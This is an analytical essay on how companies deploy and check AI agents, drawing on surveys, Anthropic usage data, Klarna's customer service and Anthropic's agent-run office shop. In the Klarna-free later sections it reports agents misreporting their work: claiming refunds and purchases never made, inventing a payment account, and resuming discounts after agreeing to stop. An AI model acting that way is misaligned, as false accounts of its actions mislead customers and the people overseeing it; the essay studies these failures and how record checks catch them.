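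Many companies also limit how far an agent can go alone. Among 60 systems, 68% take at most about 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than 5. The interviewed teams also mentioned complex problems, unpredictable plans and the need for fast replies, so the lack of a good check isn't the only reason for these limits. Only one of the 20 teams lets its agent explore freely. That agent maintains computer infrastructure, works in a sealed-off copy of the system, and has to pass automatic tests before its changes take effect. This fits the deployment claim, but it's a single case, and the team complained that its tests were incomplete.

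Few of these companies had tried to train an agent on their own processes. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models as the AI companies supply them, and only one, which works on scientific discovery, used reinforcement learning. Teams said that training takes a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it with every new model. Because companies usually haven't tried training an agent on a business process, disappointing results there are weak evidence that the process is hard to train on.

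### Which work they give to agents

Companies mostly use agents to save time. Of 66 practitioners, 80% wanted higher productivity and 72% wanted to cut the hours people spend on a task, while only 12% wanted to reduce risk. Pan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because time savings are easier to measure. A team can time the old process and the new one within days, though time saved is only a proxy measure. Seeing whether an agent prevents losses may take months. Companies may also just care more about time than about risk.

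Agents also worked outside software companies. Of 69 systems, 33 (48%) belonged to technology, 30 (44%) to finance and banking, and 29 (42%) to corporate services. With so few systems, the order could easily be different in another sample. A system could also count in several fields, so an agent that processes invoices at a software company might belong to all three.

These figures indicate that companies don't limit agents to work that a program can check. They don't show that agents do well on work that people have to judge, because the field an agent is used in doesn't identify its task. An agent at a bank may write code, and an employee may approve each reply that an agent drafts for customers. In the interviews, experts usually made the final decision, even when the agent served outside customers.

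The sample also leaves out failed agents, because the study covers only those that companies had deployed or were piloting. A company that dropped its agent because nobody could tell whether it worked would be missing. This also affects one of the most favourable results, that 83% of practitioners who had compared their agent with an alternative preferred the agent. A team that preferred the alternative would probably have stopped using the agent. A less serious limitation is that Pan and colleagues started from their own professional contacts and advertised the survey at Berkeley events, in an online course on agents and on social media. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas.

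Only 39% of teams had tested their agent against existing software or people, and 26% said no meaningful comparison existed. One team was replacing a personnel process carried out partly by software and partly by people following procedures, so it had no single system whose accuracy it could measure.

### Companies that sell AI products

While preparing their benchmark, AlphaEval, Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. They found that 63% had low confidence that an update to the underlying model improved their product. About 26% had no explicit criteria for judging it, and at 70% the developers did the testing as a side task.

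Seventeen companies had low confidence in their ability to tell whether an update helped, and 7 had no explicit criteria for what "good" means. At least 10 companies therefore had criteria but still lacked confidence. Having criteria is evidently not enough. Somebody also has to apply them to enough cases, and developers who test in their spare time may not manage that.

Pan and colleagues describe how switching to a newer, more capable model can break an agent, because the team built its instructions and tests around the old model's behavior. For this reason, some teams keep the old model running alongside the new one.

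The survey covered 27 companies, so each one accounts for almost 4 percentage points, and a company's confidence, high or low, doesn't measure what it knows. But the survey supports the deployment claim among people who work with agents every day, where the claim should be weakest.

### Checking as an obstacle in late 2026

More recent interviews suggest that better models have made checking more of a burden. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), the company's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), a Czech article about the study, counts nearly 300 uses of AI and lists how often the interviews mentioned each obstacle:

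| Obstacle | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Too much AI output to check | 49 |
| Resistance from staff | 43 |
| Need for expert review and testing | 42 |
| Sceptical customers | 13 |
| Regulation | 4 |

Checking was the most common complaint among these companies, and two of the three most common obstacles concern it, but it was not the most common cause of failure. About 19% of the uses had brought no business value so far. In about a quarter of these, or roughly 15 uses (about 5% of all uses), checking took up the time saved. The rest had failed for other reasons.

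Some errors would also get past a reviewer who only redid the arithmetic. For example, according to 虎嗅's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese article about the same interviews, a chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast was based on outdated assumptions.

All 58 companies are Anthropic's customers, and *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the researchers chose them for variety, not to represent the economy. Companies that tried AI and gave it up are again likely to be missing. The figures also cover simple assistants, such as tools that help make presentations, as well as agents.

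### How much of the use is programming

Usage records avoid some of these problems because they show what people actually did. Anthropic sorts samples of its Claude traffic by task for its Economic Index. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that in 2025 coding made up 36% of use on Claude.ai, the chat service, and 44% of traffic through the API, which connects companies' own software to the model. In February 2026, coding was still the most common use at 35%, according to The Decoder.

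Chat therefore looks stable, but programmers were moving to agents. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that coding continued to shift from conversations on Claude.ai to more automated work through the API. Chat use also became more varied. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic in February, down from 24% in November.

It's harder to say how much of all agent work is programming, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits a job into many small API calls, and Anthropic labels each one as a separate task. If a coding agent makes 40 calls to repair one function and an office agent makes one call to write a letter, programming is counted 40 times and letter writing once, though each agent finished one job. Programming's share of calls may therefore differ from its share of jobs, and neither share measures the value of the work.

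In June, Anthropic (2026) also began to sort conversations by what Claude produced. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth of conversations in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Explanations made up 17%, and documents and reports 15%. The share for code can't be compared directly with February's share for programming, which was about twice as large. The new count leaves out Claude Code, where much of the programming happens, and a programmer who asks why a program crashes may get an explanation instead of code.

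The June figures show that people use AI for a lot of work that no program can check. Among work conversations in chat and Cowork, the most common products were documents and reports (20%), explanations (9%) and email drafts (7%). In most of these, the user can read each draft and ask for changes, so a person checks the work as it goes along.

How much people delegate also depends on the product they use. The median conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. A model rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task, and the rest came from the different mix of tasks.

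Some people ask an agent to write a whole blog post, so they delegate work that a program can't check. The records don't show whether they liked the result or rewrote it afterwards, and people who write blog posts in a coding tool are probably unusual.

The ratings also don't support a simple link between how easily a task can be checked and how much of it users delegate. Calculations and translations got some of the lowest ratings for autonomy, while apps, games and presentations got some of the highest. Anthropic attributes this to easily specified tasks leaving Claude little to decide. The scale therefore measures how open-ended the task is as well as how much the user trusts the agent.

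### Other reasons why programmers use agents most

Heavy use in programming fits the view that automatic checks make agents useful, but it would also fit several other explanations.

Programming may lead Claude use mostly because so many users are programmers. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, roughly 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which account for only 4% of US jobs. Their share of Claude use was about the same as their share of respondents, so the average programmer in the survey may use Claude no more than anybody else. This doesn't explain why so many programmers became users. Programmers adopt new software tools early, and the ease of checking code could be another reason.

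The pattern across countries also suggests that programmers adopt AI before other workers do. An earlier report from Anthropic found that coding made up more than half of use in India, where Claude use is low for the size of the population, compared with about a third worldwide. Countries with heavier use had a more varied mix. If that is right, coding's share should fall as other workers start using AI, even if agents get no better at other tasks.

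Programmers also have most of their material on the computer as text, including the code, the error messages and much of the discussion about them. A credit controller, by contrast, may know from a phone call that a customer is in trouble. Programmers can also restore an earlier version of their code, so an agent can try a risky change even without tests.

AI companies have also built for programmers first. VentureBeat quotes Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of Americas, as saying that Claude changed how developers work in 2025 and would do the same for other knowledge work in 2026. Part of programming's lead may therefore come from a head start of about a year.

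Comparing tasks within one profession removes the effect of who adopts AI early. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes a study of 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research. Data analysis made up 33.7% of all sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, although Anthropic estimates that researchers spend only 27.6% of their time on it. Scientists rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than analyzing it.

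So researchers, too, favour AI for work that resembles programming. This still doesn't isolate the effect of checking, because data analysis is also digital and easy to redo. And it is only partly checkable, since a program can confirm that the calculation ran but not that the method suited the question.

A better comparison would keep the programmers and the tool the same and change only the tests. If the same people gave agents longer jobs in projects with thorough tests than in projects with few, the likely reason would be that the work was easier to check. Contract drafting offers another comparison, because contracts are also text and easy to revise before signing, but they are much harder to check than code. If lawyers with equally good tools delegated as much as programmers do, ease of checking would matter less than the claim suggests.

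### Users' impressions and measured results

Companies without good measures often ask employees whether AI helps. In Anthropic's June survey, 86% of respondents reported gains in speed and 69% reported gains in quality. The respondents were regular users, so the survey left out most people who had found Claude useless and stopped using it.

METR tested such impressions in the trial that led it to compare test results with maintainers' judgments. Sixteen experienced developers worked on real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR chose at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use the AI tools of early 2025, but afterwards they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

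This happened in programming, where work is supposed to be easy to check. Tests can show that the code works, but not how long it would have taken to write without AI. So a company that can check all of an agent's work may still not know whether the agent is worth using.

The slowdown result is out of date, as METR has since said that newer tools probably make developers faster. But it has found the effect harder to measure, because many developers no longer want to do tasks without AI, and those who agree to may not be typical. The trial is still good evidence that confident, skilled people can be wrong about the direction of an effect, not only its size.

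In the June survey, people with at least 15 years of experience gave lower estimates than people in their first year of work, by about 10 percentage points, of the share of their tasks that AI can do. Many said that AI lacks the judgement and knowledge of context that their jobs require. Experts may notice faults that beginners miss, or they may have harder tasks. The survey can't separate these explanations, so a manager who asks only junior staff could get too favourable an answer.

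Employees can also understate to their managers how much AI helps them. 虎嗅 describes an executive whose employees would not say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend their ten free hours a week walking the dog. Glean, which sells AI software for companies, found that 36% of the people who reported gains in both productivity and quality hide how much AI helps them. A company could therefore underestimate how much time an agent saves.

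Records of finished work avoid both kinds of error but have other problems. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed the same employees over time at their own company. They found that people produced more after adopting new AI tools, including more sales closed per sales representative, more contracts processed and more code. This is evidence that agents can help with business work, at least at a company whose employees know the tools unusually well.

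According to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), engineers were making 5.1 times as many commits (saved changes to the code) as in December 2025. The study compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that people deleted or reversed agent-written code about as often as human-written code. This gives no sign that the extra code was worse, although reversals reflect only the faults that somebody noticed. The number of commits is also only a proxy for output. The engineers chose when to adopt agents, perhaps just as they started a project that needed a lot of new code.

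### Changing the organisation

Another explanation for slow adoption is that agents are good enough but companies have not changed how they work. According to executives cited in Peck's *AI's anti-change agents* (2026), most businesses have bought access to AI tools without working out what to do next. A survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, cited by PYMNTS in *Anthropic Found AI Makes Impractical Work Worth Doing*, found that 34% of enterprises use AI to deeply change their core processes and products. The others become more efficient without redesigning anything.

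Few companies seem to have given agents processes that cross departments. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57% of organisations use agents for work with several stages, but only 16% use them for processes that span several teams or run from end to end. These processes need data from more systems and approval from more managers, so the lower share could be due to organisational difficulty, missing data or weak agents.

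*Working with AI* found that the most valuable uses often required a company to reorganise roles around the AI. AI Founders quotes a hospitality operations director who said that an individual has no authority to change how work gets done. For example, an employee can use an AI assistant to write a report faster, but can't get rid of the meeting where three managers approve it.

The interviews can't show whether reorganising makes an agent valuable. Companies are more willing to reorganise if the agent already looks promising, so the value may have come first.

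Reorganisation and checking are also hard to separate. Suppose two clerks write 40 letters a day to late-paying customers, and the credit controller reads each one for 3 minutes, or 2 hours in total. The company then has an agent write 400 letters a day, which would take 20 hours to read. If the controller spends a full 8-hour day reading, the company can send 160 letters. That is four times as many as before, although the agent writes ten times as many, and the controller has no time left for other work.

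Now suppose the company redesigns the process. A program checks the amounts and open disputes, and the controller reads only the 100 letters to the most valuable or difficult customers. That takes 5 hours, and all 400 letters can go out. The redesign worked because checking now takes less of the controller's time, though an interviewer might record it as a successful reorganisation.

Anthropic has met a similar limit in its own offices. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. According to the Korean summary, agents spent about 80% of interactive session time waiting for a person, and the share of work spent on managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking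 for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about automation, objects that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent costs little, and its user may be doing something more useful than answering it. The estimate of reading time is more informative because it shows that employees can't read all the output and have to choose what to check. This is true even at a company full of programmers with good tests, so automatic checks evidently don't remove the need for human attention.

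Some agents fail for reasons that have little to do with the quality of their work. *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (自由時報, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the 58 companies, describes firms that built working automations and then shelved them because staff objected, the work became unevenly distributed or nobody provided support. One law firm went back to its old process. AI Founders mentions a law firm whose centrally built tools became "zombie" applications that their intended users rarely used. Better-trained models would not have saved these projects, unless users avoided the tools because the results were poor.

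### Permissions and liability

In five of Pan's 20 cases, old systems with security and compliance rules restricted what the agent could do or where the team could deploy it. One team lets its agent write bug reports but not change the running system. Another gives the agent the same access rights as the employee using it. These limits are sensible, since 69% of the surveyed agents retrieve confidential data, but they can also keep an agent from the records it needs.

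Glean found that 54% of its most successful users either use AI tools their company hasn't approved or use approved ones in ways that break the rules, often because the official system is too slow, too narrow or cut off from their work. This suggests that permissions hold agents back. It also means that a company's official records may miss some of the AI work its employees find most useful.

Liability seems less important than technical performance in these surveys. Regulation came up only 4 times in the interviews at the 58 companies. Among the practitioners in Pan's survey, 38% ranked technical performance, including reliability, as their main challenge, while 17% ranked compliance first and 3% governance. But both studies mainly cover companies that had already decided to use AI, so they probably understate how often liability prevents adoption.

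Fear of liability is also partly a fear of errors that nobody notices. The team with the insurance agent would have less to worry about if it could easily check every request before sending it. Insurance against an agent's mistakes could help show whether companies are held back by liability or by not knowing how good their agents are, because it would pay for the damage but the company still wouldn't know how often the agent is wrong. Liability was probably the obstacle if insured companies quickly gave their agents more freedom, while uncertainty about the agent's quality is the more likely reason if they still had an employee approve every case.

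## What happened when companies gave agents whole processes

Surveys and usage records cover many companies but contain little detail about how any one process went. Klarna's customer service and a small shop in Anthropic's office are two cases that outsiders can follow over more than a year.

### Klarna's customer service

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish bank best known for letting shoppers pay later, launched an assistant built on OpenAI's models to handle customer questions in chat. According to the company's announcement, reprinted in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. That was two thirds of all customer service chats and, by Klarna's estimate, the work of 700 full-time employees. Klarna also reported that customers resolved their issues in under 2 minutes instead of 11, repeat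 inquiries fell by 25%, and customers were about as satisfied as with human agents.

The time saved is the customers', not the staff's. If a full-time employee works 160 hours a month, 700 of them have only about 3 minutes for each of 2.3 million conversations, so the old 11 minutes probably included waiting, or time when the employee was also serving someone else. The fall in repeat inquiries is also ambiguous, because customers stop asking when they give up as well as when their problem is solved.

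An AI assistant can match staff on customer satisfaction and still make service worse if it gets the easier questions. Suppose a company has 90 chats, 70 simple and 20 hard, and its staff satisfy 90% of customers with simple questions and 60% of those with hard ones. The assistant takes over 60 of the simple chats and satisfies 70% of those customers. The staff keep the other 10 simple chats and the 20 hard ones, and they also satisfy 70%. Staff would have satisfied 90% of the assistant's customers, so satisfaction across all chats has dropped from 83% to 70%.

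Klarna later said customer satisfaction had stayed steady after the launch. If that statement covers all its customers, it rules out a drop of this size. Customer Experience Dive, which reported the statement, also reported that Klarna's customer service cost per transaction fell from $0.32 in early 2023 to $0.19 two years later.

It is unclear how much of the saving came from the assistant. Fintech Takes points out that Klarna's spending on customer service and operations was already falling before the launch. It fell 16% in 2023, from $287 million to $240 million, and 15% in 2024, the year of the launch, to $203 million. AI may have contributed before the launch, since Klarna announced its partnership with OpenAI in 2023, but something else was clearly cutting costs as well.

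In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began testing a group of employees who could log in and work remotely, and promised that customers could always reach a person. While the assistant was doing the work of 700 people, thousands of people hired through other firms were still answering customers. Siemiatkowski hoped that the new group would eventually replace these "few thousand human agents", according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

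Many headlines called this a retreat from AI. OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* reports that Siemiatkowski disagreed and said the assistant was getting more of the work. Both accounts can be true, since a company can automate more of the simple questions while spending more on the people who answer the rest. The "lower quality" is harder to reconcile with the steady satisfaction Klarna reported in the same month. Perhaps the surveys missed customers who had given up, or perhaps Siemiatkowski meant something the surveys didn't measure.

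By 2026 Klarna had settled on a mixture of AI and human customer support. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes an assistant that works around the clock in more than 25 markets and can pass customers to a person if they ask. After a phone call or chat, Klarna surveys customers on whether their problem was solved and how satisfied they were. Staff can give vulnerable customers a payment holiday or a repayment plan, and can write off a debt at their own discretion. Quality teams review whether that support was fair. In February 2026 Siemiatkowski said that a growing share of Klarna's employees would be supporting customers (Mukherjee, 2026, *Sweden's Klarna surpasses $1 billion in fourth-quarter revenue*).

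According to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, a second-hand source, the assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time employees in early 2026, which would be about 21% more than in its first month. But the value of purchases made through Klarna grew by 20% in 2025 alone, so the assistant may not be handling a larger share of customers' questions. In November 2026 Klarna gave a few users a new assistant for shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*.

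### A shop run by an agent

For about a month in 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent chose the stock, set the prices, searched for suppliers, kept notes and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler.

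The agent was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also kept charging $3 for a cola that employees could get free from the neighboring fridge, even after a customer pointed this out.

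Employees easily talked the agent into discounts. One asked why it gave 25% off to Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of its customers. The agent agreed that this was an excellent point and said it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. A rule in the payment system would have blocked the discounts even if the agent kept offering them.

Anthropic measured the shop's net worth and read the agent's messages, but it didn't have a person run the same shop for comparison. Many of the customers were also trying to make the agent misbehave, and a human shopkeeper might have lost some money to them too.

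Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on a second phase, which used the newer models Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. The agent now had software for tracking customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for each item, and could collect payment before ordering. It also had to look up prices and delivery times before answering a request, so its quotes were higher and its promised waits longer, but both were more realistic. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the shop opened branches in New York and London.

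This is the clearest success among these cases, and it is easy to verify from the weekly accounts. The accounts can't show what caused it, because the model, tools and instructions all changed. Anthropic considers the required procedures among the most useful changes. It also says employees had grown tired of haggling.

Another agent, which acted as chief executive, was less useful. The shop needed its approval for financial decisions, and after it arrived the shop gave 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite the chief executive, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots.

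Counting only discounts would have made the manager look effective. Suppose the shop used to give 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $20 each month, which cost it $400. With 20 discounts and 30 refunds of the same size, it would lose $640. A better measure would add up the value of everything the shop gives away.

Avoiding some of the remaining mistakes required knowledge that nobody had given the agents. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. After reports of theft, the shopkeeper tried to hire an employee as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. A program could easily enforce either rule, but somebody would first have to foresee that a snack shop might need it.

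By June 2026 Andon Labs had moved on to a full shop and cafés, where agents make the decisions and people do the physical work. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson said of the vending machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Petersson gave no accounts to support this and has an interest in the agents' success. But Petersson also said that the shop and cafés were messier than the vending machine because they involve contractors, staff and city regulators.

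### Saying it and doing it

Andon Labs also had an agent buy supplies for a conference, with about 25 journalists from *Fortune* sending it requests. It rejected a request backed by a forged letter on hotel letterhead that named senior *Fortune* staff, but it couldn't keep up with dozens of requests at once. It lost track of several orders and noted that it had bought items when it hadn't. The night before the conference it ordered everything in a rush, and the goods arrived just in time.

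Banerjee's *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents* describes the same kind of failure at Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers. In an imagined example, an agent tells a customer that it has processed a refund. The customer leaves satisfied, and anyone who reads the conversation would approve it. But the agent never called the refund tool, and the invoice is still open in the billing system. A satisfaction survey sent right after the chat would miss the failure because the customer doesn't know about it yet.

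Banerjee's solution is to check the records and ignore what the agent claims. Salesforce's benchmark CRMAgentBench gives an agent a simulated customer database and checks it when the conversation ends. To pass, the agent must have used the right tools in the right order, changed the right records and left all others alone. An agent fails if it refunds the correct invoice but also alters another customer's record.

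The strongest model in Banerjee's results passed 96% of the easy tasks but 66% of the hard ones. In one hard task, the agent has to find a marketing campaign's identifier before it can look up the campaign's returns. In others, it has to ask a question first or refuse an unsafe request. A program grades every task, so the 30-point drop isn't due to the hard tasks being harder to check. These are test results, and Banerjee doesn't report how often Salesforce's customers encounter false refunds in practice.

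### Failures that a record check would catch

Many of the failures in these cases look like poor judgement but would have been easy to catch.

| Failure | Would a record check catch it? | What somebody must define first |
|---|---|---|
| Agent announces a refund it never made | Yes | Every such message needs a matching entry in the billing system |
| Agent notes a purchase it never made | Yes | Every such note needs an order confirmation |
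| Agent gives customers a false payment account | Yes | A list of the shop's own accounts |
| Agent sells metal cubes below cost | Yes, if the cost is on record | A minimum margin |
| Discounts come back after the agent ends them | Yes | Whether the shop gives discounts at all |
| Shop gives too many refunds | Only the total | Which complaints deserve a refund |
| Agent ignores an offer of $100 for a $15 product | Hardly, since a missed sale leaves no entry in the accounts | Which requests are worth pursuing |
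| Klarna's support gets worse | No | What good support means |

To detect the first five failures in the table, somebody has to decide once what the records should look like at the end, but no one has to assess each case. That decision can be a matter of judgement. For example, whether a shop should offer discounts depends on whether it exists to make money or to please the staff. Once the owner has decided, a program can enforce the answer on every sale.

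Checking the records can't show whether the agent should have acted at all. Each of the shop's many refunds could have been a bad decision even if it passed Banerjee's test, with the right customer, the right amount and a correct entry in the accounts.

The table doesn't show how common each kind of failure is, because some failures are more likely to be reported than others. Selling below cost leaves a receipt, and a made-up account causes complaints. If an agent gives a customer poor advice and the customer believes it, probably nobody will write about it.

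### Splitting the process

The practical remedy is to let programs check the steps that have a definite end state and leave the others to people. In *A Pragmatic View Of AI Agents In The Enterprise*, Reeve and Behrens similarly recommend giving agents narrow tasks with firm rules and human oversight where mistakes are expensive, such as in assessing credit risk. They would allow agents more freedom in work such as generating ideas, where people can throw away the bad ones. Epoch also follows this pattern by partly automating its basic charts.

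Reeve and Behrens, who write for the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, also claim that in most business processes, every output must be checked if the agent is less than 99% reliable, which cancels the gain from using it. This is too strict as a general rule, because the agent in the earlier cost example was worth using unchecked at error rates up to 19.5%.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 refund requests. Clear rules, such as a 30-day limit on returns, settle 850 of them, and the other 150 require a decision on whether to make an exception. If the agent makes record-keeping mistakes in 40 cases and a program catches 95% of them, 2 remain. If people spend 3 minutes on each request, they need 7.5 hours for the exceptions, compared with 50 hours for all 1,000.

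The weak point is sorting exceptions from ordinary cases. Klarna's report lists illness, bereavement and low confidence with money among the signs of a vulnerable customer, and Klarna expects trained employees to recognise them with "discretion and common sense". A customer may mention a death in the family only in passing. If the agent overlooks 15 of the 150 exceptions and refuses them under the ordinary rules, the record check will pass all 15, because the records correctly show a refusal.

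Checking a random sample finds few of the exceptions the agent overlooked. These 15 cases are among 865 that the agent treated as routine. If people reread 5% of the 865, or about 43, they will find fewer than one of the exceptions on average. They would have to reread about 288 to find five. It would probably take less work to have the agent refer anything doubtful to a person, even if that doubled the number of requests people have to read.

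### Missing comparisons

Companies choose which of their experiences to publish, and their interests can lead them to overstate or understate how well agents worked. Klarna had a reason to look efficient before its share sale in September 2025, which raised $1.37 billion according to The Star's *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025). It also had a reason to reassure customers who wanted to talk to a person. Anthropic's account of the shop is more credible on the failures, because they reflected badly on its own product, than on its prediction that most of them would be easy to fix. The second phase partly confirmed that prediction, but the evidence for this also comes from Anthropic.

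None of these companies has published a comparison with people doing the same work under the same conditions. Petersson suggests a company could build a "shadow copy" of itself, let an AI run it alongside the real one and see where the AI fails. This would work well for processing invoices but badly for chasing late payers, because the company would never see how a customer would have answered the shadow agent's letter.

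For such decisions, the company has to divide real cases at random. Klarna could send people some of the chats that its assistant would normally handle. If about 80% of customers are satisfied, it would need roughly 25,000 answered surveys in each group to detect a difference of one percentage point. If one customer in ten answers, that means 250,000 chats per group. At 3 minutes of staff time per chat, handling the human group's chats would take about 78 full-time employees a month. Klarna's loans last about 40 days on average, so within a few months it could also see which group repaid more reliably and which bought again more often.
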